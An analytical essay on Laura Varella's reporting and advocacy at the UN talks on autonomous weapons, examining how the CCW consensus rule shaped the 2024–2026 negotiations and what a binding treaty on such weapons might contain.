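# Laura Varella on the CCW consensus rule and the case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

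## Who is Laura Varella, and what are the talks about?

Laura Varella is the Coordinator of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation. She reports from inside the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, recording who proposed what and arguing for a treaty against the weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page, she has a background in human rights law and worked with non-governmental organisations in Brazil. She holds a law degree from the State University of São Paulo and a master's in international law from the Graduate Institute in Geneva. She joined the programme as a consultant, mainly for a project on explosive weapons in populated areas. Her advocacy reporting on autonomous weapons appears chiefly in two of the programme's series, the *CCW Report* and the *AWS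 Diplomacy Report*.

Varella's *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026), about a week of talks in Geneva that March, is typical. She follows the draft text through the week, notes that the United States wanted "good faith human judgement and care" in place of "human control", and ends by calling on states to launch treaty negotiations in November. She also mentions that delegations consulted informally on two evenings without civil society present, so reporters like her miss part of the bargaining.

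Varella isn't a neutral observer, and she doesn't pretend to be. WILPF is a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition campaigning for a treaty, and Reaching Critical Will has a seat on its steering committee, as WILPF's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* explains. The programme's staff deliver statements at the meetings they report on. In the March 2026 report, Varella several times quotes Stop Killer Robots, which her own employer helps to run. Readers can check her account of mandates and drafts against the official documents, but her descriptions of what states were trying to achieve need to be read with more care.

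### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. UN documents often call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

When an ordinary armed drone is sent to destroy enemy radars, a human operator flies it by remote control, picks out a radar and decides when to fire. With an autonomous weapon, a commander might instead launch the aircraft towards a stretch of territory, where its software searches for signals that match a stored profile of a military radar and attacks when it finds a match. Nobody approves that particular target, and at launch nobody knows which radar the aircraft will hit, or when. People still choose the area, the profile and how long the search can last, but they do so earlier and in general terms. A drone that steers itself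 but waits for a person to approve the strike would fall outside the definition.

States did not agree on their own description of lethal autonomous weapons until 2026. On 4 September that year, their expert group settled on a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Aurel Sari analyses the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Sari thinks the description may be surprisingly broad. Because it depends on capability, a sensor that could feed data to an autonomous weapon might count as part of one, even if it never does so. The description may be narrow in another respect, since a strike on an unattended radar kills nobody. Varella had objected in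 2025 that the word "lethal" could exclude weapons that only injure people or damage objects from the rules.

### How the CCW makes law

Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states concluded in Geneva in 1980 and which now has 128 parties. It is a framework convention, which means that its main text covers matters such as joining, amending and leaving the treaty, while the prohibitions and restrictions on weapons are in separate protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

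Under Articles 4 and 5 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state that joins must accept at least two of these protocols and may decline the others. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states, fewer than one in six of the present parties, have consented to it. Once adopted, a protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore enter into force without Russia or the United States, and it would bind them only if they chose to join. This makes the power to block a protocol rather odd, because a state that objects to its adoption stops others from making that law inside the CCW, even though it could protect itself by staying out.

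A new protocol usually begins with an expert group working on the subject. The parties then decide at one of their meetings to negotiate, and a conference adopts the result. The high-level meeting for such decisions is the Review Conference, which the parties hold roughly every five years.

Article 8 provides the other way, but states have not used it for autonomous weapons. Any party may propose a protocol on a new category of weapon to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the Secretary-General must convene one and invite every state, including those outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments, puts the present threshold at 65 parties. No single state can prevent such a conference from meeting, but one may still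 be able to block a protocol there, because Article 8 also requires that new protocols "be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980.

### What consensus means, and where the rule comes from

Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who both work at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describe consensus as the absence of objection in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A decision passes when no state formally objects, and asking for a vote counts as objecting. This is less demanding than unanimity because no state has to be in favour. A state can dislike half of a text, let it pass, and record its reservations afterwards.

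When states vote, a text can pass over objections, which are recorded. The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, adopted 63 texts in its 2025 session, 49 of them by vote, by Ebo and Prizeman's count, and held 160 votes on separate paragraphs. In the CCW, one formal objection blocks a decision even if the other 127 parties are in favour. The usual defence of consensus is that security rules carry weight only if the states with the weapons accept them. Ebo and Prizeman credit it with keeping militarily significant states in the talks, including some that doubt any new rules are necessary. They also report the complaint that it works as a de facto veto.

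The legal basis for consensus is weaker than the settled practice suggests. The word "consensus" does not appear in the Convention or in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), where Rule 34, the only rule on how to take decisions, just refers back to Article 8. Consensus is instead a practice that has been formally acknowledged. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records that when the parties adopted their rules for the 2001 Review Conference, the conference's President stated that they had always proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote".

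Tim Caughley, then a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, examined this in a guest post on Disarmament Insight (2011). He accepted that a new protocol needs consensus, but found no clear requirement for it in lesser decisions, such as which of two rival drafts a conference should work on. In 1980, he explained, some states had opposed writing a strict consensus rule into the treaty. They let the Convention pass by consensus because there was little left to disagree about, but they did not regard the question as permanently settled. Caughley called the result "constructive ambiguity". The ambiguity is hard to exploit, though, because the 2006 rules, which the parties used again in 2011, can change only by "a decision of the Conference", and Rule 34 governs such a decision too.

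The mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons explicitly requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023) of that year's meeting of CCW parties.

In *To Live Long and Prosper, We Must Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2025), an editorial in the *AWS Diplomacy Report*, Varella writes that some states have "interpreted" the consensus rule as a "veto power". There is little room for interpretation when the parties adopt a protocol or the expert group adopts a report, because one formal objection is enough to block either, whatever the objector's motives. "Interpreted" fits better for the decisions in between, arguably including the decision to start negotiating, where the parties follow a custom that the treaty does not plainly require.

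### From expert meetings to "elements of an instrument"

The UN began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, when Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about them in a report to the Human Rights Council. The same year, the CCW parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" the technology raised. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, the Fifth Review Conference replaced these meetings with a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties.

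The GGE first met in November 2017, and by 2018 it was considering four options. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists them: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of human-machine interaction and existing law, or no new legal measures, on the view that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already covers the matter. In 2019 the parties endorsed guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But the Group made no progress in choosing between the options. It could not agree on any conclusions in 2021, and in 2022 delegations were still presenting much the same options.

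The November 2023 mandate was meant to advance the talks. A year earlier the parties had asked the GGE only for "possible measures". Now they told it to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They gave it ten days of meetings a year and asked for a report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, with the work finished by the end of 2025 if possible. But the Group was to work "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument might be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, and the Group could also formulate "other possible measures".

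In her 2025 editorial, Varella quotes the mandate but leaves out both qualifications without marking the omission, which makes the mandate look closer to an order for a treaty than it was. She is more faithful to it in her March 2026 report, where she refers to elements for "a possible instrument or other measures".

### Discussing elements and negotiating a treaty

The dispute is about the difference between those two activities. They can look almost identical to an outsider, because in both, diplomats sit in a room in Geneva and argue over words on a screen.

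Elements are points that a future agreement could include. The GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered them from 2024 onwards in a "rolling text" that he kept revising. Its December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". If the Group agreed that people must exercise judgement and control over these weapons, that would be an element. The Group could complete its task without deciding whether a state that ignored this element would be breaking the law.

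Negotiation starts when the parties instruct a conference or a group to produce a legal text for adoption, preferably by a fixed date. Delegations then argue about their obligations, and governments later decide whether to join. A state gives up nothing by accepting an element as a fair description of the discussion, but it may view the same sentence quite differently as a draft article.

By the usual route inside the CCW, a treaty therefore needs consensus three times: when the GGE adopts the elements, when the parties decide to negotiate, and when they adopt the protocol. The GGE adopted the elements in September 2026. The process stopped at the second step in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and the Review Conference settled for "elaborate".

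Many states had thought the elements were good enough to start negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page by Stop Killer Robots' monitoring project, Automated Decision Research. By the end of the March 2026 session the number had passed 70. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise called the draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), while listing prohibitions it still wanted added.

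Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters, one more than the majority Article 8 requires to call a conference. But those parties might not all vote for one. Brazil's group had spoken of negotiating "within the CCW", and a government that endorses a text as a starting point may still hesitate to call a conference despite Russian and American objections.

### Varella's argument

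Varella's case has three steps, and she sets out most of it in the 2025 editorial. The first step is about procedure. Most states want a treaty, she writes, but "a handful of heavily militarised states" have kept negotiations from starting, which they could do only because the CCW works by consensus. She made the same charge in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

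The second step is that states need a legally binding instrument prohibiting autonomous weapons, because neither more discussion nor limits set by the companies that build the technology will be enough.

From these two she draws the third, that states should negotiate where no single government can stop them. The editorial points to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote if necessary and whose consultations are also open to states outside the CCW. She had been blunter in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, which she wrote with the programme's director, Ray Acheson, after the November 2023 meeting. They found it "impossible to envision" a treaty process in the CCW and urged states to move to "a more democratic forum".

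Varella has not held to that last step consistently. In March 2026, with more than 70 states behind the rolling text, she called it "essential" that delegations launch negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference, part of the process she and Acheson had written off in 2023. The two positions are compatible if the treaty is the goal and the forum only a means, which is how Stop Killer Robots put it that August. On that reading, the General Assembly is a fallback, and how soon states should turn to it depends on how deadlocked the CCW is.

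## How does Varella argue that consensus lets a few states block the rest?

Nobody in the CCW talks disputes that any party can stop a decision by objecting to it, but Varella criticizes how some states use that power. In *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, about the expert group's August 2024 session, Varella (2024) said that consensus there "is interpreted as a veto power" and that, however much most states agree, "it will always be a small minority that will dictate the rules". A year earlier, Varella and Acheson (2023) made much the same complaint about "a veto rule" in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*.

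Russia can block a text alone, but it needs the consent of the other 127 parties to adopt one of its own. A minority can dictate the outcome only if the majority prefers a weak text to none, or if having no agreement suits the minority. Both have happened at CCW meetings.

In her May 2025 editorial, Varella writes that some states block the rest by stalling discussion with procedural arguments, objecting to the participation of observers such as the Red Cross and campaign groups, or threatening to withhold agreement to a report until they get the changes they want. She also describes attempts to narrow the subject, either by limiting the talks to international humanitarian law and excluding human rights law, criminal law and ethics, or by insisting on the word "lethal".

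Consensus lets a state block the others by refusing the whole report unless it gets its way. Merely arguing for a narrower text is ordinary diplomacy, and Austria and Costa Rica argued just as hard for a wider one. Russia has used consensus this way on incendiary weapons, which a CCW protocol already covers. Varella reports that Russia blocked an agenda item on that protocol in 2021 and has since opposed any mention of the weapons in the parties' final reports. The 2022 report was the first since 2011 to leave them out.

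### The disputes over observers

At the parties' annual meeting in November 2023, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure, normally a formality. It wanted observers to speak only in informal mode, outside the official proceedings. At least 22 delegations, including Australia, South Korea and the United States, defended the existing practice. The Chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, made several proposals over a full day, but Russia accepted none of them, and the delegations held the whole meeting informally. Russia failed to change the rules, because the others would not consent either. But observers could now speak only informally, like everyone else, so Russia got much of what it had asked for.

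On the last day, delegations excluded observers from their discussions of the expert group's new mandate. Some of the talks continued after hours, when the UN's energy-saving measures reportedly turned the lights off. Varella and Acheson called the mandate "heavily caveated" and thought its drafters meant to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". They may be right about the motive, but they could not watch the bargaining, and their report does not show which governments asked for the caveats.

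In November 2024, Russia again refused to confirm the rules, this time with more detailed conditions. Under these, each non-governmental organisation could speak once, informally, after states had finished with every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Austria answered that states could already deal with political speeches by raising points of order. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so drastically. The dispute took up most of the first day of the three-day meeting, and the delegations again had to meet informally.

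Varella (2025), in *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm*, accused Russia of acting in bad faith and taking the expert group "hostage to its own interests" by the same method. But she also wrote that the Chair's informal consultations between sessions had "allowed for progress in several aspects of the text". The procedural dispute took up time and shut out observers, but drafting continued.

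### Four drafts in a week

The August 2024 session is better evidence that a minority can shape the text itself. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed four versions of a passage characterising autonomous weapons, and Varella judged each significantly weaker than the one before. The fourth dropped "nominal human input" and "human intervention", although most delegations had supported referring to them. Panama complained that this version contained language delegations had never discussed in plenary. Panama and Costa Rica said the Chair had left them out of his consultations, despite their active part in the group.

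No state had to cast a veto that week. A Chair who needs every state's agreement has good reason to concentrate on the delegations most likely to refuse, and can mostly count on the others to accept the resulting text. Varella's word "dictate" describes this better than it describes the disputes over observers. But the characterisation that states adopted in 2026 again refers to "intervention by a human being", so the loss was temporary.

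Russia and the United States also opposed a paragraph requiring the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Russia proposed deleting it, arguing that the group was unlikely to reach consensus on such categories. Both countries, along with India, Israel and a few others, wanted to stick to language the group had already agreed on. Pakistan replied that the group would not have needed a three-year mandate just to readopt old conclusions.

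### A meeting of 31 minutes

By November 2025 the parties had cut their annual meeting from three days to one. Varella (2025) writes in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that they skipped the general debate, adopted administrative decisions, including the dates for 2026, and finished in 31 minutes. Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda had been nominated to preside on the understanding that the meeting would be short.

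The short format is weaker evidence for her argument than it looks, because Varella does not say who wanted it and no state blocked a decision. She connects the earlier disputes with the difficulty of finding a president for the 2026 Review Conference. The Eastern European Group had given up its right to nominate one, and a Swiss diplomat, Julien Thöni, eventually took the job.

### How large is the majority?

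Support for negotiations grew quickly in the meantime. By November 2025, Varella listed 44 states that had endorsed Brazil's joint statement, two more than in September. After the expert group's last session in 2026, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 CCW parties, four more than in August.

Seventy of the 128 parties, or 55 per cent, had said they were ready to negotiate. The other 58 had not, but Varella's longest list of blocking states has only six names. Some of the 58 may have had doubts, and others may not have taken a position. Support for a treaty in principle is wider. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, which must include some outside the CCW. "Most states" is accurate on either count, but it is inaccurate to describe the dispute as everyone against a handful.

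### The expert group's report of September 2026

The expert group's final session was the first real test of the argument. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that objections from the United States and Russia might prevent an agreement. In den Bosch had already told Le Poidevin in March how hard it was to secure consensus even on non-binding elements.

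The group adopted a report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch, which also campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final text no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of the weapons, and it now covers only international humanitarian law, not international law as a whole. It also omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Russia and the United States had opposed these in August 2024, so on this point the minority got what it wanted after two years of refusing to change its position.

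The United States did not get everything it wanted. It had refused the term "human control" in March, yet in September it let through a report affirming that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with international law. The report also includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with that law. Human Rights Watch still thought the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and Aurel Sari, on EJIL: Talk!, called it "a significant diplomatic breakthrough". The concession was fairly small, because the elements created no legal obligations, but it suggests that a minority cannot simply dictate the text.

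### The Review Conference of November 2026

States then had to decide whether to turn the elements into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). A clear majority backed the 2028 deadline early in the conference, and a dozen states supported the faster plan.

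The argument about observers returned first, in the week before the conference, when two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers confined to one slot at the end of the day, which would end if any party complained that a speaker was being political. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explains that Russia was targeting the European Union, which attends as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected. Russia then blocked the agenda on the conference's opening day.

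Delegations worked on the mandate behind closed doors. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, reconstructed how the wording changed:

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
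| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. Delegates in the hallways said the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority gave way each time, presumably because a weak mandate would at least keep the talks going.

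States adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. In 2021, the parties had told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). Over five years, the task has moved from measures to elements of an instrument, and then to an instrument, though it still need not be a treaty.

Those who ran the conference presented this as progress. Thöni told AFP that states would work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which they could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). So the president still expected prohibitions to come up, though the mandate no longer mentioned them. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might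 be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The conference did not launch the negotiations that Varella had called for in March.

### Who the blockers are

Varella's lists of blocking states vary. In September 2024 she named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of central parts of the text. In a May 2025 editorial she added Australia and South Korea, and accused all six of having "consistently blocked" negotiations. She attributed the blocking tactics to only "some" of the six, which is fair, but readers cannot tell which state did what.

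These states' records differ quite sharply. Australia, South Korea and the United States all opposed Russia over observers in 2023. In 2024 Australia submitted a paper on behalf of a group of states on why observers matter, and in 2025 an Australian official was helping the Chair with the rolling text. Neither Australia nor South Korea was among the 44 states ready to negotiate that year, but not signing a statement is much less obstructive than stopping a meeting. In the accounts of November 2026, the main opponents are Russia and the United States, and Løvold specifically describes only Russia's objections in the final hours.

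Being "heavily militarised" doesn't determine whether a state blocks negotiations, either. France and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and both endorsed negotiations on the rolling text. Pakistan told the Review Conference that its decision would make or break the convention's credibility. Military strength may give a government a reason to resist new rules, but these two evidently saw stronger reasons to negotiate them.

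### Would a vote have made a difference?

In 1995, the CCW's parties adopted by consensus a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before such weapons were in general use. The military powers could accept that ban, so the consensus rule did not prevent it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats a Guardian report that the CCW has produced no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. That is true only if one excludes the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which mainly deals with clearing munitions after the fighting.

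The ban on blinding lasers shows that consensus need not lead to deadlock. But it is a poor guide to autonomous weapons, because governments find it much easier to give up a weapon they do not expect to need. Several states are already developing autonomous weapons, and campaigners say they have reached the battlefield.

A vote would almost certainly have helped in the disputes over observers. So many delegations opposed Russia in 2023 that a majority could have confirmed the rules and moved on to the agenda. It is hard to see how the European Union's place in the speaking order affected any state's vital security interests. In an article published by Reaching Critical Will and quoted by Løvold, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into a requirement, which makes it "vulnerable to strategic exploitation". The disputes over observers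 are the best evidence for both her argument and Varella's.

A vote in November 2026 would probably also have started negotiations on a protocol, but it would not have persuaded Russia or the United States to join it. The consensus rule is an obstacle to a treaty among the states that want one, but if the treaty has to bind the states most reluctant to accept limits, most of the disagreement would remain even if the voting rules changed.

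### The defence of consensus

Defenders of the consensus rule reply that it protects states' vital interests and keeps those reluctant powers in the talks. By Varella's account, fourteen states at the November 2024 meeting called the CCW "the" or "the most" appropriate forum, including five of the six states on her longer list. Supporting the CCW does not prove that a state wants to keep its power to block, since France and Luxembourg said the same and later endorsed negotiations.

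Protecting vital interests is a weak reason for letting one state stop negotiations from starting, because any state can stay out of the protocol that results. Russia might still have worried that a treaty would make its weapons look illegitimate, or would put pressure on countries that buy them. Either effect would hurt Russia, but much less than having to obey rules it had rejected.

Keeping the military powers in the negotiations is a better reason for the consensus rule, and the September 2026 report is the best evidence for it. Russia and the United States did not block a text on human control, which they could have dismissed as other states' opinion if a majority had imposed it. But they had material cut from the text in return. Varella reported that Belgium had warned in March against getting caught in a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs.

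Brazil told the November 2024 meeting that the participation of "all major stakeholders" is valuable, but is not an absolute value and should not excuse "indefinite delays". The new mandate sets a 2028 deadline for the instrument, but states must develop it by consensus, so Russia will be able to object again.

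## Why does Varella want a binding treaty, and what should it say?

Varella gives several reasons for making the instrument due by 2028 legally binding. The best is that existing law has gaps, and her opponents supply much of the evidence for this.

### What existing law leaves open

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take feasible precautions. But these rules do not specify how long a machine may keep attacking after a person has assessed the attack. Varella wrote in her March 2026 report that binding rules should state "exactly what human control means and how to achieve it".

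Suppose a commander establishes at noon that only military lorries are using a road, and launches a weapon that will search it for six hours. By five o'clock, farmers may be driving home that way. Ireland told the expert group on 1 September 2026 that the longer a weapon operates, the less the original judgement is worth, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, though they would not need constant direct control.

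At the same meeting, the United States said that control and human judgement help states comply with the law, but are not legal standards and should not become them. Turkey added that human control is not a rule of customary law, which requires consistent state practice and a belief that the law demands the practice. So two states that resist new rules agree with Varella that no existing rule requires human control as such, but they don't think that's a problem.

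Russia thinks existing law is enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form of control. This somewhat weakens its case, because a state that decides for itself what counts as control is unlikely to fail its own standard.

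The American phrase "good faith human judgement and care" has a firmer legal basis than Varella's account suggests. The United States pointed out in September that the expert group had accepted in 2019 that people make these judgements in good faith on the information they have at the time. That is a sensible way to judge a commander after an attack, but good faith depends on what the commander believed, not on whether anyone can control the weapon. The commander in the example acted in good faith at noon even if nobody can call the weapon back at five.

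### Industry and the Anthropic dispute

Varella also argues that delay lets companies build these weapons without restriction. In her February 2025 report, she cited the American start-up Anduril, which had announced a billion-dollar factory that could eventually make tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year. She also noted that Google had removed its pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that companies would also gain from early rules, which could spare them costly redesigns.

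Varella's main example of why company policies cannot replace law is a dispute from early 2026. By her account, the US Department of War pressed Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to change its terms of use. The terms prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". When the company refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk", which Varella calls retaliation. A few hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

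Varella quotes what she calls the alleged wording of OpenAI's contract. It barred the department from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". She doesn't analyse the clause, but it is probably her best evidence. If no law requires human control, the clause applies only where the department's own policy does, and the department can rewrite that policy.

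But a treaty would fix this only if the United States joined it, which looks unlikely from Varella's own reporting. An American statute would close the same gap sooner. The dispute is good evidence that limits on these weapons need the force of law, but weaker evidence that the law has to be international.

### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

In March 2025 the United States told the expert group that autonomous technology could make "smart weapons" that are more precise and less dangerous to civilians. Its delegate argued that if a computer's decision on the battlefield saves lives, using the computer is more ethical than letting civilians die. Varella (2025), in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, replied that automation often makes harm worse. She cited the civilians killed by supposedly precise drones, Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza, and experts' warnings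 that large language models sold to militaries had given "worthless" advice.

None of these examples is clearly an autonomous weapon. A language model that gives advice does not fire weapons, and ordinary armed drones have remote pilots. Lavender helps identify targets for people to approve, and Varella had called it a decision support system two weeks earlier. The definition in the Geneva drafts would not cover Lavender, so the treaty she wants could leave it unaffected. Stop Killer Robots is more careful. Its August 2026 briefing cites Ukraine as an example of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and mentions Gaza and Iran separately as examples of harm linked to military AI more broadly.

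Lavender is more useful as evidence about what human control should mean. In a statement to UN consultations in May, WILPF (2025) said reporting indicated that people spent only a few seconds confirming each target and checked only whether the name was male. If that is right, a person's formal approval may add very little, and a treaty that required only such approval would achieve equally little.

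The American argument has its own weakness. It starts with "if", and the delegate's remarks, as Varella quotes them, include no evidence that autonomous weapons have reduced civilian deaths. The ICRC answers that the most technologically sophisticated current conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians, but that doesn't show what effect autonomy had either. Even if the claim is true of some weapons, it is not an argument against the two-tier treaty under discussion, which would permit many autonomous weapons under restrictions. A precise system for destroying radars, for example, could stay in use.

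### The feminist and anti-militarist argument

Varella's argument is political as well as legal. In the March 2025 report she calls autonomous weapons "one more tool of violence and oppression" in a capitalist, patriarchal, colonial and racist world. WILPF develops the idea in an unsigned statement, which shouldn't be treated as her own text. The organisation predicts that rich states will develop the weapons, then test and use them on countries of the Global South and on marginalised people at home.

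Most of the case for a treaty does not depend on feminism or on opposing armies. A government that sees nothing wrong with armies can still want to know what the law requires of its officers, or worry that a supplier may change its terms of use next year. People who reject feminism can still be concerned about discrimination, since software can perform worse on some groups of people. The GGE on LAWS included measures against bias in its December 2025 rolling text.

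Varella's confidence that military benefits cannot outweigh the harm does depend on her politics. Readers who think some wars are necessary, and that better weapons might shorten them, will want evidence on precision, which neither she nor the United States provides.

### What the treaty should contain

The recommendations in Varella's February 2025 report follow the two-tier approach, although she sometimes writes of "prohibiting autonomous weapons" as though she wanted to ban them all. WILPF does ask for a general ban in its statement, with a moratorium on development in the meantime. The table compares her recommendations with the positions of the campaign and the Red Cross in 2026, and with the rolling text of December 2025.

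| Issue | Varella | Stop Killer Robots | ICRC | GGE on LAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that do not allow meaningful human control | Ban | Rules on meaningful human control, with no separate ban spelled out | Ban on unpredictable systems | Ban on use where systems cannot comply with humanitarian law, or where users cannot anticipate and limit effects as it requires |
| Systems that target people | Ban | Ban | Ban | No specific ban |
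| Other systems | Rules to ensure meaningful human control in practice | The same rules on control | Limits on targets, area, duration, situations and scale | States "should" ensure human judgement and control, through similar limits |
| Human rights law and ethics | Include both, and international criminal law | Address the ethical problem of weapons that target people | Human rights law as a reason for the ban on targeting people | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law, and "due regard for ethical considerations" |

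The biggest difference is over weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed banning any system that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

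For the remaining weapons, the Red Cross wants to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target. The December rolling text had a looser limit, to "military objects", but that limit was gone by the final session. Varella's recommendations do not address this question.

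Varella's ban would handle human control differently from the rolling text. Under the text, states should keep control when they use a weapon. Human Rights Watch objects in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the text does not make a lack of control grounds for prohibiting the weapon itself. A state could argue that a system nobody can redirect after launch still complies with humanitarian law if its targets are predictable enough. Under Varella's ban, the state would also have to show that people retained meaningful control.

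Human rights law matters mainly because police might use autonomous weapons. It permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a stricter standard than the one for attacking enemy soldiers in war. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey objected in September that bodies of law other than humanitarian law were not designed to regulate hostilities. Portugal replied that human rights law applies in armed conflict too, but Turkey's view prevailed in the final report.

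### How a definition could exclude a weapon that destroys vehicles

A small drone could be designed to disable vehicles, not to kill people. It would search an area for anything with the shape and heat of a military lorry, land on the bonnet and burn through the engine. Nobody would check before it attacked, so it could still hit a farmer's lorry by mistake, or attack while the driver is in the cab.

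In March 2025 Singapore suggested that "lethal weapons mean weapons that are designed to kill". Russia said lethality meant at least ending lives, might include damaging people's health, and did not cover damage to objects. Singapore's definition would not cover the lorry drone, and Russia's would not cover it when it worked as intended. Varella reports that Norway objected that such readings would narrow the subject to anti-personnel weapons. They would also defeat the Red Cross's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to military objects, because weapons aimed at objects would fall outside the definition.

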